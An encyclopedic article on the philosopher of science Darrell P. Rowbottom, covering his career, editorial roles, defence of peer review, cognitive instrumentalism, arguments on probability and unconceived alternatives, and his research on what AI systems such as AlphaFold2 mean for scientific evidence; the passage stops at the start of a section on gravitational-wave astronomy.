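# Darrell P. Rowbottom: career and work in the philosophy of science and AI

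## Education, academic posts and editorial work

Darrell P. Rowbottom is a philosopher of science and a professor at Lingnan University in Hong Kong. In much of his work, he examines how much we can learn from the success of science about parts of the world that nobody can observe, and he argues that we can learn less than scientific realists think. In *The Instrument of Science* (2019), he sets out his position, which he calls cognitive instrumentalism. He also writes on scientific method, probability and the nature of belief, and, since 2022, on what the success of artificial intelligence in science shows.

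Nobody has ever seen an electron, but physicists use the theory of electrons to predict the colours of light that atoms give off, to explain why copper conducts electricity, and to build microscopes, and the predictions come out right. Scientific realism is the view that successful theories like this one are typically at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. A realist therefore concludes that electrons exist and have roughly the mass and charge that physicists assign to them. Anti-realists reject some part of this view, and most deny that success is good evidence of truth about unobservable things. They can doubt that working microscopes prove that electrons exist without claiming that there are none. Instrumentalists are anti-realists who hold that science is chiefly a tool for predicting, understanding and handling what we can observe. They value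 the theory of electrons for what it lets people do with wires, screens and chemicals.

### Education

Rowbottom earned a BSc in physics from the University of Bristol in 1999. He then moved to philosophy at Durham University, where he took a postgraduate diploma in 2000 and a master's degree by thesis in 2001. He completed an MSc in history and philosophy of science at the London School of Economics in 2002 and a PhD at Durham under the metaphysician E. J. Lowe in 2005. These dates, and most of those below, come from Rowbottom's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023).

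On a staff page written in about 2015, Rowbottom says he left physics because he was fascinated by quantum theory and by "what my lecturers (wrongly!) thought that it tells us about the world". Physicists agree very closely on what quantum theory predicts for a given measurement but disagree about what, if anything, it describes between measurements. A student can therefore trust the predictions and still doubt the lecturer's picture of reality. Rowbottom later defended a similar attitude towards science in general.

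In 2017 Durham gave him a second doctorate, the Doctor of Letters (DLitt). This is a higher doctorate, which a university grants for work already published or accepted for publication rather than for a new thesis. According to Lingnan University's *Prof Darrell Rowbottom receives prestigious higher doctorate*, Durham requires work of high distinction that makes a substantial and original contribution to its field.

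### Academic posts

His first full-year post was a teaching fellowship at the University of Aberdeen, from 2006 to 2007. He then spent a year as a Templeton Postdoctoral Fellow in Philosophy of Science in the School of Physics at the University of Edinburgh. He was also a visiting research fellow in philosophy at Bristol that year.

For a 2011 paper, Rowbottom drew on research at Leeds, Edinburgh and Bristol into collaborations between condensed matter physicists and molecular biologists. The biologists tended to find the physicists' models too coarse and idealised to be useful. They also had a narrower idea of what counts as an experiment, and were less willing to include computer simulations. Rowbottom argued that both attitudes came from the biologists' objection to idealisation, which simulations also involve. In the same year he guest-edited a journal issue on where physics and biology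 meet.

From 2008 to 2011 he was at the University of Oxford, as a British Academy Postdoctoral Fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy and a Junior Research Fellow of Pembroke College. The British Academy funded his project on group rationality and the dynamics of inquiry. By the end of the fellowship he was giving the university's core lectures on the philosophy of science.

Lingnan University hired him as an associate professor in 2011 and made him a full professor in 2013. He headed the Department of Philosophy from 2015 to 2018. Since 2022 he has also been a Senior Research Fellow of Hong Kong's Research Grants Council, which distributes public research money to the city's universities. The fellowship funds a project that Lingnan lists as running until June 2027. Rowbottom gives both titles on a staff profile online in mid-2024.

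Rowbottom has also done a good deal of university administration. Colleagues elected him to Lingnan's Senate for 2013 to 2015, and he stayed on it until 2018, through his years as head of department. He sat on the university's research committee and its sub-committee for research ethics. Within the department, he chaired the postgraduate admissions panel from 2013 to 2019. From 2017 to 2019 he also chaired the committee that prepared the department's submission to Hong Kong's research assessment exercise. He joined the team that developed the master's programme "AI and the Future". By March 2023, four doctoral students had passed with him as chief supervisor.

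He kept up his ties with Durham, where he held senior fellowships at the Institute of Advanced Study in 2014, for work on *The Instrument of Science*, and in 2018. He was also an honorary professor of philosophy at Durham from 2015 to 2018. In 2017, Shanxi University in mainland China made him a visiting professor in perpetuity. He was a visiting fellow in the Department of History and Philosophy of Science at Cambridge in 2019 and at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science in 2021, where he worked on the manuscript of a short book, *Scientific Progress*. In 2021 he also won a second-class research award from China's Ministry of Education for a paper on unconceived theories, according to Lingnan University's *LU Philosophy professor clinches prestigious research award from Mainland’s Ministry of Education* (2021).

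### Editorial work

Rowbottom has edited journals for most of his time in Hong Kong. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), the philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright write that an editor usually sends a submission to one to three experts on its topic, reads their reports, and accepts or rejects the paper, with or without revisions. Heesen and Bright add that sociologists call editors gatekeepers because a fairly small group of them has the final say on many papers.

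His most senior editorial position was at *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science*, where he became editor in chief of Part A in 2018. The journal began in 1970 as a single title, split into two parts in 1995 and gained a third in 1998. The added parts covered modern physics and the biological and biomedical sciences. According to WordDisk's encyclopaedia article on the journal, the three parts merged again in January 2021. Rowbottom, Rachel Ankeny and James Ladyman wrote an editorial on the merger, which PhilPeople's *Department Members* page lists among the Lingnan department's publications. From 2021 to 2022 Rowbottom's title was "Editor (A Section)", which suggests that the merged journal kept separate editors for its old parts.

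Rowbottom has been an associate editor of the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, which publishes in every area of philosophy, since 2012. In 2011, the year he arrived at Lingnan, he brought some of the journal's work to his department by proposing and negotiating an editorial hub there. According to the journal's recruitment notice, *Call for expressions of interest*, an associate editor looks at a submitted paper, finds suitable referees and, once their reports are in, makes a recommendation to the editor. Associate editors do no copy-editing and do not have to write reports of their own. The journal receives about 750 new papers a year and accepts 8 to 10 per cent of them. It aims to give each associate editor no more than about 25 a year. Its *Editorial Team* page currently lists 36 associate editors, two of them, including Rowbottom, from Lingnan.

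Rowbottom became a coordinating editor of *Theory and Decision*, a journal about decision-making, in 2015. Neither his March 2023 curriculum vitae nor the entry *Theory and Decision (Journal)* in Lingnan University's research database gives an end date, but that is weak evidence that he still holds the post. In 2009 he became an editor for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing whose volunteer editors check what belongs in each subject category. He took on the categories for the philosophy of probability and for scientific method. He still listed both roles in 2023, though this too is weak evidence that he still holds them. By 2023 he had also joined the editorial boards of the *Asian Journal of Philosophy* and of Synthese Library, a book series.

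### The defence of peer review

Heesen and Bright want to abolish prepublication peer review, the procedure that editors like Rowbottom run. Under their proposal, scientists (including philosophers) would decide for themselves when a paper is ready and publish it by posting it in an online archive. Much of mathematics and physics already works almost this way. Other researchers could comment, and authors could post revised versions. Experts would still review papers, but only after publication, so no editor could prevent a paper from reaching readers. Journals would continue as curated collections of papers that were already public.

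Heesen and Bright judge the proposal only by whether it would help scientists produce knowledge efficiently. Findings would circulate sooner, and researchers would spend their reviewing time on papers they thought deserved it. Universities would also save money. Heesen and Bright cite an estimate that publishing and distributing a journal article costs about £4,000, while keeping one in a large online archive costs about $10. To the worry that bad work would get through, they answer that almost any paper can pass review somewhere eventually, and that reviewers are poor at telling good papers from bad. In one study of a leading medical journal, reviewers agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

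Heesen and Bright admit that they lack evidence on two points. Journalists and policymakers treat peer review as a stamp of approval, and it is hard to know what they would do without one. Readers faced with an unfiltered archive might also turn to authors they had already heard of, which would strengthen the Matthew effect, the tendency of famous scientists to get more than their share of the credit. Still, they find that every factor they consider either favours abolition or favours neither side. If they are right, there are no known losses to weigh against the gains.

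Rowbottom replied with *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, which had also published the original paper. He accepts the original paper's standard for the sake of argument, but objects that it overlooks the harm to knowledge that changing from one system to the other would cause. He argues that it also misses some ways in which review before publication may help to avoid bias, and some harms that might follow if many more papers were published.

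Heesen and Bright rely on the present system having no advantages to weigh against the case for change, so Rowbottom does not have to show that it is better overall. One real advantage would be enough to require the weighing they hoped to avoid. However, they ask defenders of peer review for empirical evidence, and Rowbottom writes of "potential" benefits and disadvantages, so a good deal depends on who has to prove what. The burden of making the change looks like the hardest of his objections to set aside, since Heesen and Bright do not account for it, although a one-time burden might be worth accepting for a lasting gain. They say more about bias, citing some evidence, which they call ambiguous, that reviewers mark down women's work, and a common complaint that reviewers favour prestigious authors. If those complaints are sound, review before publication adds some bias of its own, and someone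 would have to measure whether it removes more than it adds.

In *Habgood-Coote on Levy*, a review of Levy's work on journals, Joshua Habgood-Coote divides participants in the continuing debate into revolutionaries, who would replace pre-publication review, and reformers, who would improve the journals by, for example, making them non-profit. He counts Heesen and Bright among the revolutionaries. Rowbottom's three objections weigh against replacing pre-publication review but are compatible with many reforms.

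His worry about the number of papers also bears on a later, more mathematical case for the revolutionaries. In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025) start from a result by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each member of a jury is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and the members judge independently, then the larger the jury, the more likely the majority is to be right. If each juror has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a jury of 100 is wrong about 38 per cent of the time, and in a jury of 100,000 about once in 10 billion. The three philosophers acknowledge that no paper will ever have 100,000 reviewers, but on the same assumptions five reviewers do better than three. They expect open review to supply the extra reviewers, partly because journals now throw away the reports on rejected papers, whereas public reports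 would accumulate.

This works only if each paper gets more reviews. Arvan and colleagues concede that if open review led to fewer reviews per paper, their theorems would favour the journals. They assume that academics would review as many papers as they do now. If researchers also posted many more papers than journals now publish, the same hours of reviewing would be spread over more papers, and some might get no reviews at all. Arvan and colleagues propose a trial that would settle the question, but nobody has run it yet. It would test the system in a single subfield and collect several years of data on whether the papers that reviewers rate highly go on to have more influence than the rest.

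## Books and arguments on method, probability and realism

### Popper, Kuhn and the division of labour

Rowbottom's defence of peer review concerns how researchers should divide the work of producing and checking ideas. He had already asked a broader version of that question in *Popper's Critical Rationalism* (2011) and in two papers on the philosophers of science Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn.

Popper held that scientists can never show a general theory to be true, or even probable, because it covers endlessly many cases and they can observe only some. He thought they could only propose theories, try to refute them, and prefer those that have best withstood criticism. He therefore wanted scientists to attack the dominant theories of their time, whereas Kuhn wanted most scientists to develop and defend those theories, because he thought only people who trust a theory will spend years working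 out its details.

Rowbottom argues that both men were wrong to expect every scientist to do much the same job at any given time. If some members of a group develop a theory while others try to break it, the group benefits from both attitudes, even if no single member has both. The dispute is then about how many scientists should defend a theory, how many should criticise it and how many should invent alternatives. In the second paper, from 2013, he showed how to calculate an answer from assumptions about scientific method and about how evidence supports theories. He offered this as a proof of principle, so a real laboratory could not use it to decide how many critics it needs.

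Rowbottom keeps some of Popper's ideas and rejects others. Popper proposed a measure of corroboration, which scores a theory by how well it has survived tests. Rowbottom showed that nobody can apply this measure if, as Popper also argued, general theories always have zero probability. In a 2010 paper, Rowbottom criticised the idea that theories improve by something like natural selection, with tests eliminating the weak ones. He argued that this process need not produce theories that are closer and closer to the truth, even if experiments are reliable.

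### Probability and Bertrand's chords

*Probability* (2015) is a textbook on what probability statements mean. Suppose a forecaster says that the chance of rain is 70 per cent. On the subjective interpretation, the figure is how confident the forecaster is. On the objective Bayesian interpretation, it is how confident anyone with the forecaster's evidence ought to be, and on the logical interpretation, it is how strongly that evidence supports rain. A frequency theorist takes the figure to mean that it rains on 70 per cent of days like this one. A propensity theorist takes it to describe a tendency in the atmosphere. Rowbottom favours a group-level interpretation, on which a probability can be the betting odds that a group of experts agree on.

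The older, classical interpretation suits dice better than weather. It relies on the principle of indifference, under which outcomes are equally probable if you have no reason to expect one more than another. The nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand challenged this principle with a geometry problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference. If you randomly draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle), how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

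One way to choose a chord is to start it at a corner of the inscribed equilateral triangle and let the other end fall anywhere on the circumference. The chord is longer than a side of the triangle if it ends on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circumference, so the probability is 1/3. A second way is to pick a radius, choose any point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, and chords closer to the centre are longer, so the probability is 1/2. A third way is to choose the chord's midpoint from anywhere inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint falls within half a radius of the centre, a region with a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4. The principle of indifference seems to permit all three calculations.

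In a 2013 paper, Rowbottom compared drawing a chord to cutting a cake, and objected that none of Bertrand's solutions covers all the possible cuts. Fixing one end of the chord leaves out every cut that misses that point, and fixing a radius leaves out every cut not at right angles to it. The midpoint method covers more, but it cannot distinguish the cuts through the centre, which all share a midpoint.

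A defender of Bertrand's calculations could answer that a circle looks the same from every side, so the choice of starting point or radius makes no difference, and that cuts through the centre are a negligible share of all cuts. That would bring back the three conflicting answers. If Rowbottom is right, those who rely on the principle have no answer, and he says the paradox is then harder to solve than people thought. Either outcome is a problem for the principle. The case also shows how much a probability depends on the list of possibilities one starts from, and Rowbottom's main argument against scientific realism concerns possibilities missing from scientists' lists.

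### Cognitive instrumentalism

Rowbottom, in *The Instrument of Science* (2019), defends three theses:

- Science makes theoretical progress mainly when it gives people more power to predict observable things, or more understanding of them.
- People should take scientific talk about unobservable things literally only so far as it involves observable properties, or analogies with observable things.
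- Scientific claims about unobservable things are probably not approximately true, and are not likely to change in ways that bring them closer to the truth.

Rowbottom supports his claim about progress with a long study of the pendulum. When a bob of mass m hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back towards the middle with a force F = −mg sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ (they differ by about half a per cent at 10 degrees). Replacing sin θ with θ makes it easy to see that the force grows in proportion to the displacement, so a small swing takes about as long as a slightly larger one. Rowbottom then adds back what the simple equation ignores, such as air resistance. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews counts 18 numbered equations by the end. The fuller equations are closer to the truth, but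 they are harder to use and make the pattern harder to see. The reviewer concludes that scientists often prefer idealisations because they are better than the truer alternatives. Realists can accept this, however, since the simple equation works by approximating the fuller ones.

The claim about literal talk is more controversial. In *The Instrumentalist's New Clothes*, Rowbottom (2010) starts from the old empiricist idea that we can understand a word for something only if we have experienced that thing or can describe it in terms of things we have experienced. This still lets us talk about much that we cannot observe. If you keep halving an apple, you eventually hold a piece too light to feel, but it is reasonable to say that it still presses on your hand. We can also say literally that an atom resembles the solar system, provided we mean only that electrons orbit something much bigger that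 attracts them.

Physicists describe electrons by their mass, charge and spin. Rowbottom suggests that mass and charge are arguably observable, because we can see large objects attract and repel each other, but that spin is not. A cognitive instrumentalist may therefore believe in something with the electron's mass and charge, and treat its spin as a convenient fiction for explaining its behaviour. Rowbottom treats virtual particles the same way. Two uncharged metal plates very close together in a vacuum attract each other, and physicists often explain this by saying that fewer kinds of virtual particle fit between the plates than outside them. A thoroughgoing realist takes the attraction as evidence that virtual particles exist. A cognitive instrumentalist replies that some of them would have negative energy, which makes no sense on the concept of energy we derive from moving objects.

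Ed Brandon (2019), reviewing the book for *Metapsychology*, objects that physicists never meant "spin" literally. An electron would have to rotate faster than light to produce the effects we observe, which is physically impossible. The literal reading is therefore ruled out by other physics, not by the fact that nobody can observe spin. Brandon would say that electrons have a real property somewhat like the rotation of a ball. He thinks that Rowbottom underestimates what people can do with language, and that the line between observable and unobservable is too vague to support a theory of meaning. Rowbottom grants that the line is vague but points to clear cases on both sides, such as rabbits and quarks. These cases show that there is a distinction, but to show that it limits what we can understand, Rowbottom needs the empiricist idea about words, which Brandon rejects.

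### Unconceived alternatives

In 2010 Rowbottom claimed only that his position was a reasonable alternative to realism. In the book he goes much further, saying that claims about unobservable things are probably not even approximately true. Much of his case comes from an argument that the American philosopher Kyle Stanford published at length in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists can choose only among the theories that somebody has thought of. Stanford argues from history that they have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence just as well, including ones that later scientists accepted. Aristotle, for example, never considered Newton's physics. Stanford infers that today's theories probably also have rivals that nobody has thought of.

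Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, restates the argument so that it does not depend on an inference from past to present. He uses Bayes's theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h once scientists have evidence e:

P(h given e) = P(h) × P(e given h) ÷ [P(h) × P(e given h) + P(not-h) × P(e given not-h)]

The last term, the probability of the evidence if h is false, is hard to know because it depends on how well every rival to h predicts the evidence, including rivals that nobody has thought of. Suppose, for illustration, that h starts with a probability of 50 per cent, and that the evidence is 90 per cent likely if h is true and seems only 5 per cent likely if h is false. The evidence then raises the probability of h to about 95 per cent. Now somebody thinks of a rival that deserves half of the remaining 50 per cent and predicts the evidence as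 well as h does. The probability of h drops to about 65 per cent, although nobody has made a new observation.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed avoiding the problem by comparing h only with rivals that people have thought of. Rowbottom answers that the best of these theories may still be far from the truth. He asks realists why they are confident that the rivals nobody has thought of would make no difference.

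He then extends the argument from theories to other products of science, such as explanations. Newton's theory of gravity accounted for so much about the tides that, according to the oceanographer David Cartwright, eighteenth-century British scientists saw little point in studying them further. But the tides at a given port also depend on the shape of the coast and the sea floor, and on kinds of wave that nobody had yet described. Mathematicians struggled for well over a century with equations for the tides even in seas of idealised shape. Newton's contemporaries therefore could not have known how much of the tides his theory would explain, and those who thought it had settled the matter were relying largely on faith. They had judged the theory on its explanatory power while unaware of some of the conditions that any good explanation would have to include.

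Scientists can also underrate a theory if nobody has thought of the models needed to get predictions from it. Physicists took over a century after Newton to develop some of the mathematics that brought out the full predictive power of his mechanics. The available evidence also depends on which methods, instruments and experiments people have thought of. Doctors could have run blind trials for centuries before the first recorded one, in the late eighteenth century. Lacking an idea may even affect what people observe. Archaeologists who had never heard of rabbits might record an ancient drawing of a rabbit as one of a duck. Finally, Rowbottom asks whether there are values, or marks of a good theory, that nobody has recognised yet. This paper won him the Ministry of Education award.

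The argument poses a serious challenge to realists, but it does not obviously establish the claim in the book. If nobody knows how good the missing rivals are, nobody knows how probable the accepted theory is, and its probability could still be high. Rowbottom himself concludes in the paper that agnosticism is more prudent than realism. To show that theories are probably not approximately true, he would need some reason to think that there are many good rivals, perhaps from the kind of historical inference that he sets aside. Brandon takes the book to recommend agnosticism, while Stathis Psillos (2022), in *Re-inflating the Realism-Instrumentalism Controversy*, classes Rowbottom's view as a new form of denialism, the view that the unobservable things in our theories do not exist.

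Psillos, a leading realist who had already written *Against Cognitive Instrumentalism* with Lisa Zorzato, replies that instrumentalists have no special claim to the usefulness of science. If a theory correctly describes hidden causes, it will also be right about their visible effects, so realists expect it to be a good instrument too. Instrumentalists add only that theories are nothing but instruments, and Psillos thinks Rowbottom's softer word, "primarily", amounts to the same claim. That seems unfair to Rowbottom, who allows that we may have found something like electrons. But Psillos is right that the usefulness of theories cannot decide the issue, since both sides expect it. He then attributes that usefulness to the truth of theories, as in the no miracles argument, but an unconceived rival that worked equally well would weaken this argument.

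The philosopher Moti Mizrahi raises another objection by applying Stanford's argument to philosophy. If philosophers also keep missing serious alternatives, they should not trust their own conclusions, and Stanford's argument defeats itself. *On Mizrahi's argument against Stanford's instrumentalism* replies that this objection is inadequate. The objection is weaker against an agnostic than against someone who claims that our theories are probably wrong, because an agnostic can doubt philosophical conclusions as well.

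The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews welcomes the extended argument but sees nothing in it that favours instrumentalism over other kinds of anti-realism. The reviewer is a constructive empiricist, who thinks science aims only to be right about observable things and that scientists can remain agnostic about the rest. Rowbottom also cites psychological experiments to argue that philosophers find realism attractive because people are overconfident about explanations involving things they cannot see. The reviewer notes that one research group ran these studies, mostly on Yale undergraduates. Even a well-supported account of why people believe in realism would not show that it is false.

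In 2023 *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science*, which Rowbottom had helped edit until 2022, published a forum on the book. The contributors included Leah Henderson, who wrote about reorienting the realism debate. In his three-page reply, Rowbottom said he did not have space to answer every comment.

### What counts as scientific progress

Rowbottom's claim that science progresses mainly through prediction and understanding conflicts with the accounts of two other philosophers. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses when knowledge grows, and Ilkka Niiniluoto that it progresses when theories gain verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth. As Tambolo (2011) explains, the move from Newton to Einstein counts as progress on Niiniluoto's account even if Einstein's theory is also false, provided it is closer to the truth.

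Rowbottom uses thought experiments to argue against both. In *Intuitions* (2014), a collection he edited with Anthony Booth, he describes thought experiments as "argument pumps", a means of drawing out arguments.

Against Bird, Rowbottom imagines two equally advanced planets whose scientists hold the same true theories, with justification on one planet and without it on the other. Bird's account of progress requires justification, because an unjustified belief is not knowledge, but Rowbottom thinks science can progress on both planets. Niiniluoto replies that beliefs without any justification do not belong to science. In *Scientific Progress Without Increasing Verisimilitude* (2015), Rowbottom answers that he and Niiniluoto mean different things by "justification". He means evidence that makes a theory probable. On Popper's view, scientists never have such evidence, although they do have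 reasons for preferring one theory to another.

He also offers a version of the case that avoids the dispute. Somebody who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a true and justified belief, but by luck, so most philosophers would not call it knowledge. Scientists on one planet could hold true and justified theories by similar luck, and Rowbottom would still credit them with progress. A survey had found that many ordinary people also think progress can occur without justification. Rowbottom declined to use it as support because he thinks only people who know a good deal about science can judge such cases well.

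Rowbottom argues against Niiniluoto by imagining physicists who have found the true general theory in their field and know it. If progress just means getting closer to the truth, they can make no further progress. But the theory might be too complicated to yield predictions, or so tangled that nobody can see how one quantity affects another. The physicists would still have useful work to do, and Rowbottom says it would be odd to dismiss it as mere engineering. He adds a case in which chemists can pursue only one of two projects. One would give them the true theory, and the other the greatest possible predictive power and understanding. They choose the second, and he thinks this is at least as good a choice as the first.

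Realists can answer that the chemists' choice is impossible, because nobody can understand something through a false theory. Niiniluoto holds that only a true theory can explain adequately. Rowbottom follows the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that understanding does not require truth, and he admits that this disagreement is crucial. If he were wrong about it, he could still base his example on predictive power alone. A false model can be more useful than a true one. Sailors, for example, can navigate by imagining the stars on a sphere that turns around a stationary Earth, which is easier than using any truer model. Whether such a model can count as equally good science depends on how much one values truth for its own sake.

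In *Scientific Progress* (2023), a short book from Cambridge University Press, Rowbottom argues that science has no overarching aims and that the standards for judging its progress are ultimately subjective. Many philosophers assume instead that science has aims and that these determine what counts as progress. Rowbottom calls his view "quasi-error theoretic". It partly resembles error theory about morality, which holds that moral judgements presuppose facts that do not exist.

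In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Progress* (2002), which he last revised in 2024, Niiniluoto writes that a definition of progress should give us a standard for judging the choices that scientists have made and could have made. A subjectivist can still judge those choices, but has no neutral standard to appeal to when somebody else values truth more than prediction. That makes it harder for Rowbottom to say that Niiniluoto is mistaken about progress. Rowbottom's own thesis that science progresses mainly through prediction and understanding also seems to depend on what he and like-minded people value.

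## How Rowbottom came to study AI in science

### Simulations and thought experiments

Rowbottom was interested in what computers contribute to science more than a decade before he published papers about AI. His 2011 paper on physicists and molecular biologists was partly about whether a computer simulation counts as an experiment. Rowbottom thought the complexity of living things was a key reason for the biologists' doubts. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas while ignoring most of what its individual molecules do, but a biologist who leaves one protein out of a model may lose the effect under study. He also concluded that systems biology, which models many parts of an organism together, does not offer a real alternative to the physicists' way of modelling.

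In 2010 Rowbottom spoke at a Paris conference called "Thought Experiments and Computer Simulations: Same End, Different Means?". He reversed the question in the title of his talk, "Different Ends, Same Means!". In 2015 he gave a talk in Italy called "Why Computer Simulations Cannot Replace Thought Experiments". Both titles fit his view that thought experiments are a means of drawing out arguments. Galileo, for example, imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster because together they weigh more. To simulate this, a programmer would first have to decide whether the tied stones count as one object or two, which is what Galileo's argument is about.

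### Two accounts of evidence

AI first appeared in Rowbottom's work at the end of a paper about evidence. Suppose doctors report that 1,000 patients took a contraceptive pill every day and none became pregnant. This looks like good evidence that Mary will not become pregnant while she takes the pill. The doctors then learn that all 1,000 patients were infertile before the study began. Their report is still true, but it no longer seems to be evidence about whether Mary will become pregnant.

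The philosopher Peter Achinstein concluded from such cases that we need to investigate the world to find out whether one fact is evidence for another. On the rival account, evidence claims are a priori, meaning we can assess them without further observation. Logic and probability determine how strongly a statement supports a hypothesis on this account, and the only fact we need to check is whether the statement is true.

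Rowbottom (2013) defends the second account against Achinstein in *Empirical evidence claims are a priori*. In the 2011 conference version, he calls the doctors' report e and the hypothesis about Mary h. He adds a working assumption, b, that the study was not flawed, and puts the probability of h given both e and b at 1. Without b, one could say that e leaves the probability of h at 0.5, because the report does not rule out flaws in the study, but then it is hard to see how any study could support h. When the doctors discover the infertility, they learn that b is false, but they learn nothing new about how strongly e and b together would support h. For Rowbottom, the case shows only that it can be hard to find out whether our evidence is true.

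A probability of 1 seems too high, since even a sound study of 1,000 patients leaves some chance that Mary is an exception. Rowbottom's reply would still work with a lower probability, as long as it depended only on e and b. The content of b is a bigger problem. Researchers cannot list every possible flaw in advance, and if b just means that nothing prevents e from supporting h, it assumes what Achinstein says they must investigate.

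In 2011 Rowbottom suggested that the a priori view is at the core of progressive research in AI and in computational social epistemology, which uses computer models to study how groups acquire knowledge. In the published paper he argued more cautiously that the two accounts fit scientific practice equally well, but that studying AI might separate them. This is probably because scientists can rely on judgement that nobody has spelled out, whereas a programmer who wants a machine to weigh evidence has to give it a rule. The a priori account would be favoured if one set of rules worked in every field, and Achinstein's if programmers had to study each field before writing rules for it. Machine learning makes the test less clear, because these systems learn which data to rely on from examples. Achinstein could call that an empirical investigation, and Rowbottom could treat the examples as more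 background information.

### The project on contemporary and future science

From 2014 to 2017, Rowbottom had a HK$494,000 grant for work on computational social epistemology and scientific method. In 2021 he won his Senior Research Fellowship, worth HK$7.8 million (about US$1 million), which funds the project "Philosophy of Contemporary and Future Science" from 2022 to 2027.

The project's description on the website of the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre (HKCRC) presents AI as one of several changes in how scientists work, alongside others such as computer simulation, very large databases, and research that combines physics, chemistry and biology. Two of the project's questions continue the 2011 paper: how far simulations can replace experiments in the laboratory or the field, and how scientists from different areas can resolve conflicts about what counts as a good method. The team also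 asks which tasks scientists should give to AI, what they gain and lose by doing so, and how the changing social structure of science affects what we should expect from science.

Rowbottom's core team is Rowbottom and two other philosophers, André Curtis-Trudel and William Peden. Curtis-Trudel also has a degree in computer science and worked at Lingnan from 2022 to 2024, according to the University of Cincinnati, his next employer. Rowbottom was an external examiner of Peden's doctoral thesis at Durham in 2017. The collaborators include the physicists Tjonnie Li and Wilson Poon, the chemist Colin Bain, the astronomer Martin Hardcastle, and Alexander Bird, whose account of scientific progress Rowbottom rejects. Li has been an adviser and has also co-authored work with Rowbottom, starting with a 2023 conference paper about machine learning and measurements dominated by noise.

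The project's publications soon focused mainly on AI. Besides the papers discussed below, Rowbottom and his colleagues have written two on whether the no miracles argument applies to AI. He is editing a forthcoming collection, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Science*, with Curtis-Trudel and David Barack. In a chapter for the collection, *Learning Curves in Orbit*, Stuart and Winters (2026) used qualitative research to explore how space scientists think about AI. The scientists mainly cared whether AI could help them solve specific problems and extend their abilities in useful ways, which is close to what Rowbottom counts as progress.

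The project works closely with the HKCRC, which is also part of Lingnan's philosophy department. Curtis-Trudel was a fellow of the centre. Rowbottom's curriculum vitae of March 2023 lists no position there, and the project's questions about AI concern scientific method, not catastrophes. His only publication about threats to humanity up to 2023 was *Which threats to humanity should we teach about?* (2020), a two-page comment in an education journal replying to an editorial called "The Armageddon Club". Its subtitle, "Decision theoretic guides", refers to the theory of choice under uncertainty. His 2008 talk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large risks to humanity, was about Kuhn and Popper.

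### Evidence outside the head

In a 2014 paper, Rowbottom argued that what philosophers of evidence call "background knowledge" is better called background information, because it need not be believed, justified or true. He had also argued that when experts agree on a probability, that probability can rest on their combined information, even if no single expert has all of it. In *Evidence, computation and AI: why evidence is not just in the head* (2023), Rowbottom, Curtis-Trudel and Peden go further, arguing that scientific evidence can include things that no scientist has ever thought about, or ever could.

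Automated systems make it harder to hold the view they oppose, that evidence has to be in somebody's head. That view is natural if evidence is whatever persuades people, since a scientist has to read a measurement before it can change the scientist's mind. But suppose a robotic telescope records a million stars overnight, and a program calculates from the records that some hypothesis about stars is very probable. In the morning an astronomer reads only the result. On this view, the astronomer's evidence is a single line of text and the million records are not evidence at all, yet the line is worth believing only because of the records. It seems better to say that the records are the evidence and that the computer has calculated what they support.

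The hypothesis gets its support from all million records together, and nobody could keep that many in mind at once. So it does not help to reply that evidence is whatever scientists could think about, even though the astronomer could read any one of the records.

Rowbottom and his colleagues' case study is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. By 2022 the company had released predictions for about 200 million proteins, far more than biologists will ever examine one by one. The system processes its data as long lists of numbers, many of which may not match any concept biologists have.

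This conclusion fits the a priori account of evidence well, because on that account support is a relation between statements and does not depend on anybody having considered them. Achinstein could accept the conclusion too, since the patients' infertility mattered before anyone knew about it. If evidence can exist without anyone being aware of it, a theory may be much better or worse supported than any scientist realises.

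The best objection is that evidence is supposed to guide what people believe, which it cannot do if nobody can access it. On the definition in *Resistance to Evidence & Epistemic Proper Function*, a fact is evidence for someone only if that person is in a position to know it and it makes the hypothesis more probable. This definition allows for evidence outside a person's mind, so it could include a record that the astronomer has not opened yet, but it would exclude facts that nobody could ever know. Rowbottom and his colleagues could answer by distinguishing the evidence that exists for a hypothesis from the evidence a particular person has. That would save their conclusion but make it less striking, because scientists deciding what to believe would still have to rely on evidence they can use, including reports from their machines.

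AlphaFold2 raises a further difficulty for the argument. In *Can generative AI produce novel evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn ask whether an AI system's output is evidence or only a hypothesis, which matters, they point out, because researchers treat the two differently. A telescope records light from the stars, but AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape without any contact with that protein, using its sequence and what it learned from data on other proteins. A biologist who counted the prediction and those data as separate evidence would be counting some information twice. The argument is therefore stronger for automated measurements than for AI predictions.

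### Gravitational waves and unconceived alternatives

Computers may also help scientists with the problem of unconceived alternatives. Stanford's argument assumes that today's scientists are no better than earlier ones at thinking of serious rivals to their theories. Some realists deny this, because scientists can now test theories more severely and search more thoroughly for alternatives. In *Computational science and unconceived alternatives* (2025), Curtis-Trudel, Rowbottom and Li consider whether the growth of computing supports the realists, using gravitational-wave astronomy as their example.

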